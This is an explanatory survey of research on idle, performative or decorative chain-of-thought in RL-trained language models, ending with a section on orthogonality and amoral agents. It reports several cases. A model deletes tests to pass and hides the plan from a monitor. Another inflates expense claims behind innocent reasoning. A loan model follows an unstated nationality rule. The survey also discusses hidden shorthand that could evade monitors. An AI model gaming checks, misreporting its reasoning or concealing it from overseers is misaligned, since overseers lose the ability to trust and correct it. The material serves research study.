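$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}), \qquad A = r-\bar r.$$

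Here $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The average reward $\bar r$ is taken over several responses to the same question, so the *advantage* $A$ measures how much better this response did than the average. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one pushes them all down. Since the rule multiplies every token's term by the same $A$, a decisive calculation and a pointless remark get equal credit for a correct answer.

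Suppose the scheduler is a language model and writes 100 responses to one booking problem. Half are right and earn 1, and half are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. A useless remark about fairness to rival firms appears in 30 of the right responses and 20 of the wrong ones. The responses that contain it have an average advantage of

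$$\frac{30(+0.5)+20(-0.5)}{50}=+0.1,$$

so this batch reinforces the remark. If it had appeared in 25 of each, the average would have been zero.

The effect over many batches depends on why the remark accompanied success. If it was chance, the next batch may push the other way. The expected push is zero, so the remark's frequency drifts like that of a gene with no effect on reproduction. The drift slows once the model almost always or almost never writes the remark, because the model then rarely produces the alternative and training has few examples of it to reinforce.

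The remark's link with success will last longer if both depend on an earlier step. Suppose half the responses begin by checking the delivery date, and only those come out right. The remark follows in 60% of them and in 40% of the others, which gives the same 30 and 20 as before. Every response that checks the date has an advantage of +0.5, whether or not it contains the remark. Those with the remark raise its probability and those without it lower it, and on average these effects cancel. But training also makes checking the date more common, and the remark becomes more common with it. Once every response checks the date, 60% contain the remark, up from 50%. Useless DNA next to a useful mutation spreads in the same way during a selective sweep.

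After that, little in training will remove the remark. When every response to a question is right, all the advantages are zero, so the outcome reward has no further effect. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the original, which helps preserve any useless text the original tended to write. Weight decay can't selectively remove the remark if the weights that produce it also produce useful text.

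### Reasoning left over from training

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares written reasoning that does not help to vestigial organs. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to make chains of thought efficient, with every token useful to the model, but came to see them as partly a record of what had accompanied high reward. On this account, a model can learn to reach an answer either by writing out the steps or within a single forward pass. Once it can reliably do it in a single pass, both methods earn the same reward, so training does not favour reasoning that explains the answer.

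In the main example, *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, to write some reasoning about each loan application and then recommend approval or rejection. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

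The model's reasoning discussed income, age and employment, which it weighed differently for the two groups, but never gave nationality as a factor. When a Canadian man's yearly expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called the deficit a minor concern. For an American with otherwise identical details, it treated the same deficit as a sign that he might not repay the loan.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model no longer needed this reasoning, and Arditi tested the prediction by forcing the model to give its recommendation immediately. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%. With a modified prompt that no longer asked for reasoning, agreement was 81.3%. The two nationalities were equally common, so guessing would have given 50%. The model therefore kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

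Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had never practised answering at once. The modified prompt seems to have helped, which fits this explanation. But the remaining gap of 18 percentage points could also mean that the reasoning still mattered, and another experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that it did. They took 1,200 responses in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite. The recommendation therefore depended more on the reasoning text than on the application. This is not very surprising because, as a commenter pointed out, the reasoning often ended with a judgement such as "likely to repay the loan on time".

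When Arditi let the model add to the old reasoning before answering, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue, only 37% did. So the new nationality influenced what the model wrote next, which influenced the recommendation.

The loan model's reasoning therefore affected its recommendations, but it was partly redundant because the model could often follow the rule without it. The arguments in the text didn't determine the recommendation. Nationality affected whether the text was favourable, and the model then based its recommendation on the text. Another commenter described the reasoning as a cache, a convenient place to store a decision the model had already made. This commenter expected the model to rely on it less with longer training, because looking directly at the nationality is less prone to error. Arditi and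 colleagues trained for at most 300 steps, so they didn't test this prediction.

They did find evidence that reward favours reasoning that accompanies success. In other versions of the task, the rule depended on a different attribute, such as gender, education or whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. Before training, they measured whether the model was more often right when it used that attribute in its reasoning. Training tended to make such reasoning more common if the model had been right more often with it, and rarer if the model had been right less often. For example, the untrained model treated a surplus as a reason to approve. This helped when the rule was to approve people with a surplus, but hurt when the rule was to approve people with a deficit. The changes in reasoning were modest, even though the model's recommendations came to follow almost every rule closely.

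Useful reasoning may also become useless during training. Biddulph discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could earn reward on programming tasks by deleting the tests that checked its work. When it was rewarded only for the outcome, it wrote a short plan to delete them. When a monitor also penalised it for mentioning such plans, it wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph guesses that the long attempt was left over from early in training, when the model deleted the tests only after failing to solve the problem.

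A commenter found a clearer case of idle reasoning in a model that filed expense claims. Training rewarded larger payments but penalised any explicit plan to lie. The model learned to inflate the numbers in its answers while writing innocent reasoning, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted the reasoning. The commenter could not get the same result for behaviour that required planning.

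This suggests that reasoning is most likely to become idle on tasks that a model can do in one forward pass. Most tasks for reasoning models are harder than that, but Biddulph expects some useless text on those too. For example, a model might be able to do five steps of a twenty-step proof in each pass and still write out all twenty.

### Training on forty puzzles

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning changes during training on a much wider range of tasks. They used 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a computer can mark, such as rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudokus. For each task, they trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the answer.

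Their main measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), applies the truncation test at every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when cut off after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) is the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ of "yes". JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, up to 1 bit. A model that is as sure of its answer at the start of its reasoning as at the end scores 0. The score is highest when the answer becomes likely only in the last few tokens.

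A low score doesn't always mean that all the reasoning was useless, because the measure averages over the whole text. If the first tenth of the reasoning determines the answer and the rest is padding, the score can't exceed about 0.1, even if the model would fail without that first tenth. Like other truncation tests, the measure can also mislead because the model may redo the missing steps without writing them down.

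CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Tasks that began with higher scores tended to end with higher scores (rank correlation 0.40). This fits how outcome rewards work, since training can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces at least occasionally.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether another model could follow the reasoning. They removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the second model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning is probably self-contained. Scores on this test fell on 17 tasks. In one task, which involved changing a grid of numbers step by step, the trained model got more answers right but wrote only a vague plan, with none of the intermediate grids. A Llama model of similar size ended up writing only "reasoning process here",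 a placeholder from its instructions, before its answers to one kind of number puzzle. So useless reasoning can shrink almost to nothing even without a penalty on length.

CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, probably because the model couldn't solve these problems without writing out the steps. But across the puzzle tasks, gains in accuracy and gains in CIR were only weakly correlated (0.17), and that correlation could easily be chance.

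Yu and colleagues trained a second version of the model to answer each question directly, to find out whether the reasoning helped the model learn. On tasks where both of their measures had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison avoids the main problem with the loan test, because the second version had practised answering without reasoning. So on the first group of tasks, training without written reasoning worked at least as well as training with it.

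These small models had not previously learned to write long reasoning before answering, so the exact proportions may not apply to large reasoning models. Yu and colleagues found more tasks with low scores in a model half the size. In a seven-billion-parameter model, some tasks still had a CIR close to zero, but the reasoning usually became clearer during training.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

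A model may write useless reasoning because it hasn't learned to write anything better. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate the reasoning in solutions from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They left out the final answers so the model would learn how to approach the problems.

Without these examples, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With two or eight examples, it ended between about 0.18 and 0.28, and with 64 or 512 it reached about 0.4. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Written reasoning could therefore help a great deal on these tasks. Outcome rewards had not developed useful reasoning because the model rarely, if ever, produced any for them to reinforce.

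Their second remedy needs no examples from a stronger model. It adds the CIR score to the reward:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, causal importance rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The reasoning also became easier for the second model to follow. Rewarding clarity directly had similar benefits, including higher causal importance.

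But an answer can depend on reasoning that makes no sense. After training with the CIR reward, the model was given a puzzle that asked for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and then answered 557. A reward for causal importance encourages a model to leave its answer open until late in the text, but not necessarily to reason well. Accuracy didn't improve, so the extra dependence on reasoning seems mostly to have given the model a different way of getting the same results.

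### When thinking is costly

A developer can also discourage useless reasoning by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. Suppose two correct responses differ only in that one contains 400 idle tokens. Without a penalty, both receive a reward of 1 and have an advantage of zero. A penalty of 0.0005 per token lowers the longer response's reward by 0.2, to 0.8, while the shorter one still receives 1, leaving aside the tokens they share. Their advantages are then −0.1 and +0.1, so training favours the shorter response.

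The penalty applies equally to useful tokens, so a 400-token check is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. If the check corrects a wrong answer in one case out of ten, it adds 0.1 to the average reward, but the penalty subtracts 0.2, and training will tend to remove it. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty would subtract only 0.04, and training would tend to keep it. But any penalty, however small, would remove reasoning that was idle in training, such as the scheduler's thoughts about live animals.

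Like any selection pressure, the penalty can work only if there is variation, in this case in the length of responses. In practice there almost always is, so training can usually begin by favouring the shorter ones.

Recent models can do much less written reasoning with little loss of accuracy. BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026) describes a version of Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that the company trained to think less. Across twelve benchmarks, it used 38.9% fewer thinking tokens on average, and up to 69.1% fewer, while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. It got stuck in a loop in 0.8% of responses, down from 3.6%, so some of the saving came from eliminating repetition. The other reasoning removed was not necessarily useless, because the new model might do the same reasoning in fewer words. Benchmarks may also miss the loss of checks that matter only in unusual cases.

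Reasoning sometimes gets shorter even when the reward depends only on the answer. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions. At first, the models wrote more without becoming more accurate. Then accuracy and the amount of reasoning rose together until both levelled off. Finally, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues compare this to a person learning a new skill, who has to think through each step at first but can eventually do it automatically.

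They also took models trained on one kind of task and tested them on the other two. Scores there began to fall when the reasoning was longest, and fell further as it shortened. This could mean the models were replacing general methods with habits that worked only on the training task, as the small networks did when they "ungrokked". But longer training could have independently caused both the lower scores and the shorter reasoning.

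The evidence for this sequence of stages is fairly weak. Each run lasted only 100 iterations, and Singh and colleagues checked the models every 50, which leaves very few points for a curve that rises, peaks and falls. They also combined results from different models and tasks, so the curve may not match any single run. They list one DeepSeek model at 7 billion parameters in one place and 23 billion in another. They report that the trained models kept their performance when the reasoning was switched off, but give no separate figures for this.

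### Shorter reasoning that is harder to read

A commenter replied to Biddulph's account of vestigial reasoning by arguing that a length penalty would mostly eliminate it on familiar kinds of input, if training otherwise rewarded only the outcome. Useless tokens would then lower the reward and bring no benefit. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, but advised against using one because it would also reward a model for fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens. The model might develop a private shorthand, or hide its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. The commenter expected only minor effects of this kind.

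The OpenAI model that deleted tests may have shown a mild version of the problem. Its reasoning left out words such as "the" and "is", but still included the long and apparently useless attempt to solve the task. Biddulph suggests that some responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training favoured more concise writing. If so, pressure on length had made the wording harder to read but had not yet removed the useless reasoning.

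Penalising the content of reasoning can also change the text without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written thoughts. The pressure reduced the model's use of words related to cheating by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%.

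Biddulph suggests that developers could limit hidden reasoning by paraphrasing each sentence during training. A paraphrase would preserve the ordinary meaning but disrupt any code that depended on the exact wording. It would do less to prevent a model from moving its reasoning into the forward passes, where a length penalty doesn't apply.

Text that does not help a model may also have some value to the people who monitor it. With a length penalty, the loan model would probably have learned to write no reasoning, since it could apply the nationality rule without any. Biddulph compares its leftover reasoning to fossils, from which biologists can learn about an animal's ancestors even though the animal has changed.

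## How much of what reasoning models write has no effect on their answers?

In the models researchers have tested, between about 30% and 90% of the written reasoning has no measurable effect on the final answer. The share depends on the model, the difficulty of the question and what counts as having no effect. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models answering questions in mathematics, logic and science. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*), so outsiders can't run the same tests on it.

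### The point where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues applied the truncation test to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They used two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The probability of the model's eventual answer usually rose in one large jump at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

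On average, the jump came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end, but this varied by model. Gemma's answer often settled after only 13–23% of its tokens, leaving 77–87% of its reasoning after that point. For gpt-oss-20b, the answer often settled after 43–68%, leaving 32–57%.

In a second test, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

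This comparison is a little uneven, because corrupting the later text left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to rely on, while corrupting the earlier text also involved deleting everything after it. The 72% figure also means that corrupting the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model doesn't simply ignore that text, even if it makes no difference when it is correct.

Scalena and colleagues dropped runs in which the model was right with no working, and those in which the reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped runs in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, which would have confused the measurement. This overlap affected 57% of Gemma's runs on AIME. The share of useless text is probably higher on the easy problems they left out.

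They also trained a small classifier to detect from the model's internal state when the model had settled on an answer, and stopped the reasoning there. This saved up to 55% of the tokens in a typical run, but as little as 6% for gpt-oss-20b on the logic puzzles, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. On the easier mathematics problems, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first sign that it had settled saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved only 26% of the tokens but kept 98% of its accuracy.

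The later text might have uses that these tests don't measure, such as helping the model answer a follow-up question. Scalena and colleagues also didn't test agents that use tools, and such agents may not produce a single final answer.

### Answers that the text has not yet revealed

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compares three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal state. The second is to force the model to answer early. The third is to ask another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far has indicated an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model has largely settled on an answer but is writing as if the question were still open. The paper calls such reasoning performative.

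Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. To measure performativity, they compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions was performative too.

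On a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses (41%), the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that.

Larger models tended to settle on an answer earlier. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A large model may only need to recall a fact to answer a question that a small model has to work through in writing.

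Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with these results. They excluded questions the models could answer without any working, which probably explains part of the difference, because Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those questions.

### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested one sentence at a time. They changed the numbers in a sentence by at most 3, or deleted the sentence if it had no numbers, and forced an answer straight after it. They then measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, giving a change $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$, and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, giving $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$. The *true-thinking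 score* of a step $s$ is the average size of the two changes:

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

The second measurement helps to detect redundancy. A step may seem unnecessary because earlier steps contain the same information, but still be enough to produce the answer when those earlier steps are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it shifts the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer. Large effects were rare. In a seven-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above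 0.3.

The score is probably too low for early steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so changing an early step may make no difference because the model can't solve the problem yet, even if later steps depend on it. A late sentence that restates the answer can score highly because the model can copy the answer from it when the earlier numbers are wrong. This may be why later steps scored higher on average, although Scalena and colleagues found that late text has little effect.

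Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's reasoning mostly preserved its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The remaining half may include the sentence that states the answer, which weakens this evidence. In a more convincing experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 examples after removing the low-scoring half of the reasoning steps. The model's reasoning on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

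### Why the shares differ

The highest figures come from *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,880 correct solutions by four reasoning models to school and competition mathematics problems. For each solution, the study found the earliest step after which the model gave the right answer when forced to answer immediately. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and the test. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step was enough to get the right answer for at least half of the solutions.

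| Study | What counts as having no effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Text after the largest jump towards the final answer, on problems that need written working | 32–57% of tokens for gpt-oss-20b, 77–87% for Gemma |
| Boppana and colleagues | Whole responses in which the probe is at least 90% confident throughout | 41% of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single steps that barely change the answer's probability | About 30–60% of steps |
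| Zhai and colleagues | Steps after the first correct forced answer | 61–93% of steps |

Zhai and colleagues included problems that the models could solve with no working, which raises the share. They also counted from the first correct forced answer, even if cutting the reasoning later would have produced a wrong one, so a lucky early guess makes the rest of the reasoning look unnecessary. Easy problems don't explain the whole share, though, because it was still 46–85% on the hardest problems in their competition set. They attribute the excess to rewards that ignore length.

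A truncation test also doesn't show whether the missing text was idle or redundant. Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial solutions to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning. The share of unnecessary steps in Qwen3-30B's solutions to the competition problems fell from 91% to 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be better at finishing the problem silently, in which case much of the text it didn't need was redundant.

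### Checks that find nothing

Much of the text after a model has settled on its answer is rechecking. Like going through a pilot's checklist, a check can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing, and the truncation results can't show that these checks aren't worthwhile. Scalena and colleagues locate the point of commitment by looking back from the final answer. If a late check overturns a wrong answer, the probability of the final answer jumps there, so they count the check as useful reasoning. The text after the jump therefore contains mostly checks that found nothing.

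Some later reasoning corrects errors. In many runs, gpt-oss-20b was confident of a different answer before it reached its final one. These runs were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for runs that went straight to the final answer.

The value of checking depends on how often the first answer is wrong. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models similar to OpenAI's o1 got the right answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, although later solutions used about 40% of the tokens. The later solutions could therefore have corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Whether that justifies the extra tokens depends on how much a mistake matters.

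A check is also useless if the model ignores its result. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a model made errors in its earlier steps and its check was correct, but it still gave the wrong answer. They got the model to follow its check in up to 51% of these cases by strengthening an internal signal linked to high-scoring steps. They selected the cases because the model had ignored the check, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

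*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, tests more directly whether reconsidering helps. It identifies an internal signal that leads a model to interrupt itself with words such as "Wait" or "Actually". Removing the signal roughly halved the rate of these interruptions but didn't change accuracy, across several model families and in both mathematical and other reasoning. If the lost interruptions had often corrected errors, accuracy should have fallen.

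However, the other half of the interruptions remained, and they may have been the useful ones. A model can also correct itself without writing "Wait". *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found backtracking in only 3–10% of the reasoning segments it examined, so a small benefit from half of the backtracking might be hard to detect.

Other studies suggest that whether backtracking helps depends on the task. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), backtracking hurt performance on factual questions but helped with arithmetic with altered rules. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their internal state instead of in text. The models switched answers in 32% of cases, and were 34% more accurate when they did. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option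 closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the models were rejecting superficially attractive answers.

A model's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is reconsidering. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" before the answer's probability jumps usually extends or revises the reasoning, while one after the jump usually introduces a double-check or summary. Scalena and colleagues found that such words were about equally common before and after the model settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues found turning points, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, about half as often per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that turning points partly reflect real uncertainty. But they found no consistent link between a turning point and a change in the probe's prediction within the next ten steps.

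### Text that gives the model room to compute

Text can help a model even if its meaning is irrelevant, because each extra token gives the network another position where it can compute. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a small network could learn to use rows of dots in place of written reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues, this required special training on reasoning that the network could carry out in parallel.

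Some larger models can use filler without such training. Brauer and colleagues cite a result by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In their own tests, Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in text, could produce the filler itself. Writing 25 counting tokens before answering raised its accuracy on small systems of equations from 29% to 46%.

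Filler is a poor substitute for written reasoning, though. Qwen3-235B did better with filler than with no reasoning on some of the tasks in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), but worse than with written reasoning. On one arithmetic task, its accuracy stayed near zero with every kind of filler. Brauer and colleagues found that computation over filler looked more like a single forward pass spread across many positions than a written derivation, in which each result feeds into the next step.

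Meaningless text might still be useful to a model, which is a bigger problem for Zhao's method than for truncation. Zhao's method changes a number but leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so a step it labels "decorative" might still allow extra computation. Truncation removes that computation along with the meaning, so if the answer stays the same, neither was necessary in that case.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a way to separate the two. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and $p'$ its probability after a change to that reasoning. They compute

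$$\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')},$$

which is near 0 if the change makes no difference and near 1 if it makes the answer much less likely. They calculate this once with the reasoning removed and once with reasoning of equal length from an unrelated task. If the first score is high and the second is near zero, the model needed the room but not the content.

### Reasoning on hard questions

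Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with five open models. They gave each model increasing portions of its own reasoning and forced it to answer. Depending on the model, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 31–42% with no reasoning and 49–73% with all of it. They also replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

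| Text supplied | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

For these models, the content of the reasoning mattered far more than the extra computation it allowed. But more reasoning didn't always help. On GPQA-Diamond, the models answered 7–11% of questions correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with their full reasoning.

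Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the reasoning. This is compatible with the finding that answers often settle near the middle, because the settling point varies between questions. Average accuracy can keep rising as more answers settle, even if each answer changes at a single sentence.

Whether reasoning affects the answer can depend on the prompt as well as the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared responses to the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. Without the hint, a response usually contained at least one step that changed the model's expected result by at least 0.1, and the change lasted. With the hint, most responses contained no such step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint mostly determined its answer, raising agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%.

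On hard problems, even reasoning that seems to come after the decision may be necessary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports experiments that cut off a model's reasoning at the point where it appeared to have committed to an answer. This removed padding on tasks with simple answers, but on tasks that needed a lot of computation it sometimes removed work the model still had to do.

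Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured progress by restarting a model 128 times from various points in its reasoning on contest problems and counting how often it reached the right answer. A few short passages sharply raised the success rate, often because they contained a key insight. Long stretches left it unchanged, but the model may still have needed them, just as it may need to write out a long multiplication that it gets right every time. In a further test, weaker models solved problems they had previously been unable to solve after receiving as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning.

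## Would an agent that does not care about morality go on reasoning about it?

An agent that doesn't care about morality would probably keep reasoning about it when dealing with people who do care. To foresee a complaint or win an argument, it has to know what people will think is wrong and why. It would have much less reason to ask what it ought to do itself, since the answer wouldn't change its choice. This conclusion fails if no one can judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it, or if thinking about morality tends to make agents care.

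### Intelligence and goals

The question assumes that an agent can reason well and still not care about morality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a general version of this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

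Yudkowsky's Arbital article distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can have any goal that is feasible to pursue. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, beyond whatever difficulty the goal itself involves. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out in the same way.

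Neither form implies that such agents are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that nearly all pairings of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that all pairings are about equally likely. The first could be true even if nearly every real training process produced agents that cared about morality.

### Can a moral judgement leave someone unmoved?

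*Moral internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. *Moral externalists* hold that someone can make that judgement without being motivated at all. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of specialists in the nature of moral judgement accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% externalism.

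The standard test case is the *amoralist*, who understands morality well but is unmoved by it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and never feels inclined to follow it. Externalists accept that this professor makes real moral judgements, while internalists reply that the professor doesn't mean them. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such people use "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what others call obligatory".

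If externalists are right, an agent's moral judgements can have no effect on what it does. The scheduler can conclude that a job is wrong and book it anyway. Whether it keeps drawing such conclusions depends on how much effort they take and what other uses they have.

If internalists are right, a moral judgement must affect what an agent does in some situations, but it can make no difference in a wide range of others. Suppose judging a job wrong lowers its worth to the scheduler by 2. A job worth 100 falls to 98, but declining is worth only 90, so the scheduler still books the job. The judgement would change its choice only in a close case, such as a job worth 91. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an artificial agent might be neither.

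A strict internalist would say that a verdict that doesn't motivate the agent at all isn't a moral judgement. This only changes what we call the scheduler's reasoning. The step still runs and still lowers the total by 0.5 per job. As Dung points out, internalism is a claim about when we may describe someone as making a moral judgement, not a prediction of how they will behave. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists can call it insincere, but their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

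A stronger kind of internalism, which Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", holds that knowing what is right motivates every being that understands it. On this view, an agent that doesn't care about morality can't be reasoning about it with full understanding. Someone who held this view could say that a paperclip maker doesn't truly understand rightness, even if it predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about it. Bostrom similarly argues that even if fully grasping the moral facts motivates anyone who grasps them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

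### The argument for dropping it

Under the value-of-computation rule, the scheduler wastes 0.5 by working out whether a job is morally wrong if it doesn't care about the answer and has no other use for it.

Bostrom argues that an agent may even discard something it does care about. If part of its goal takes a lot of storage or processing and rarely makes a difference, the agent has a reason to delete that part. Suppose again that wrongness lowers a job's worth to the scheduler by 2, and that it changes the scheduler's choice on one job in a thousand. Checking for wrongness then gains the scheduler at most 0.002 per job, less than the 0.5 that checking uses, so it should stop checking. If storing the rule uses more than 0.002 per job, it should delete the rule too.

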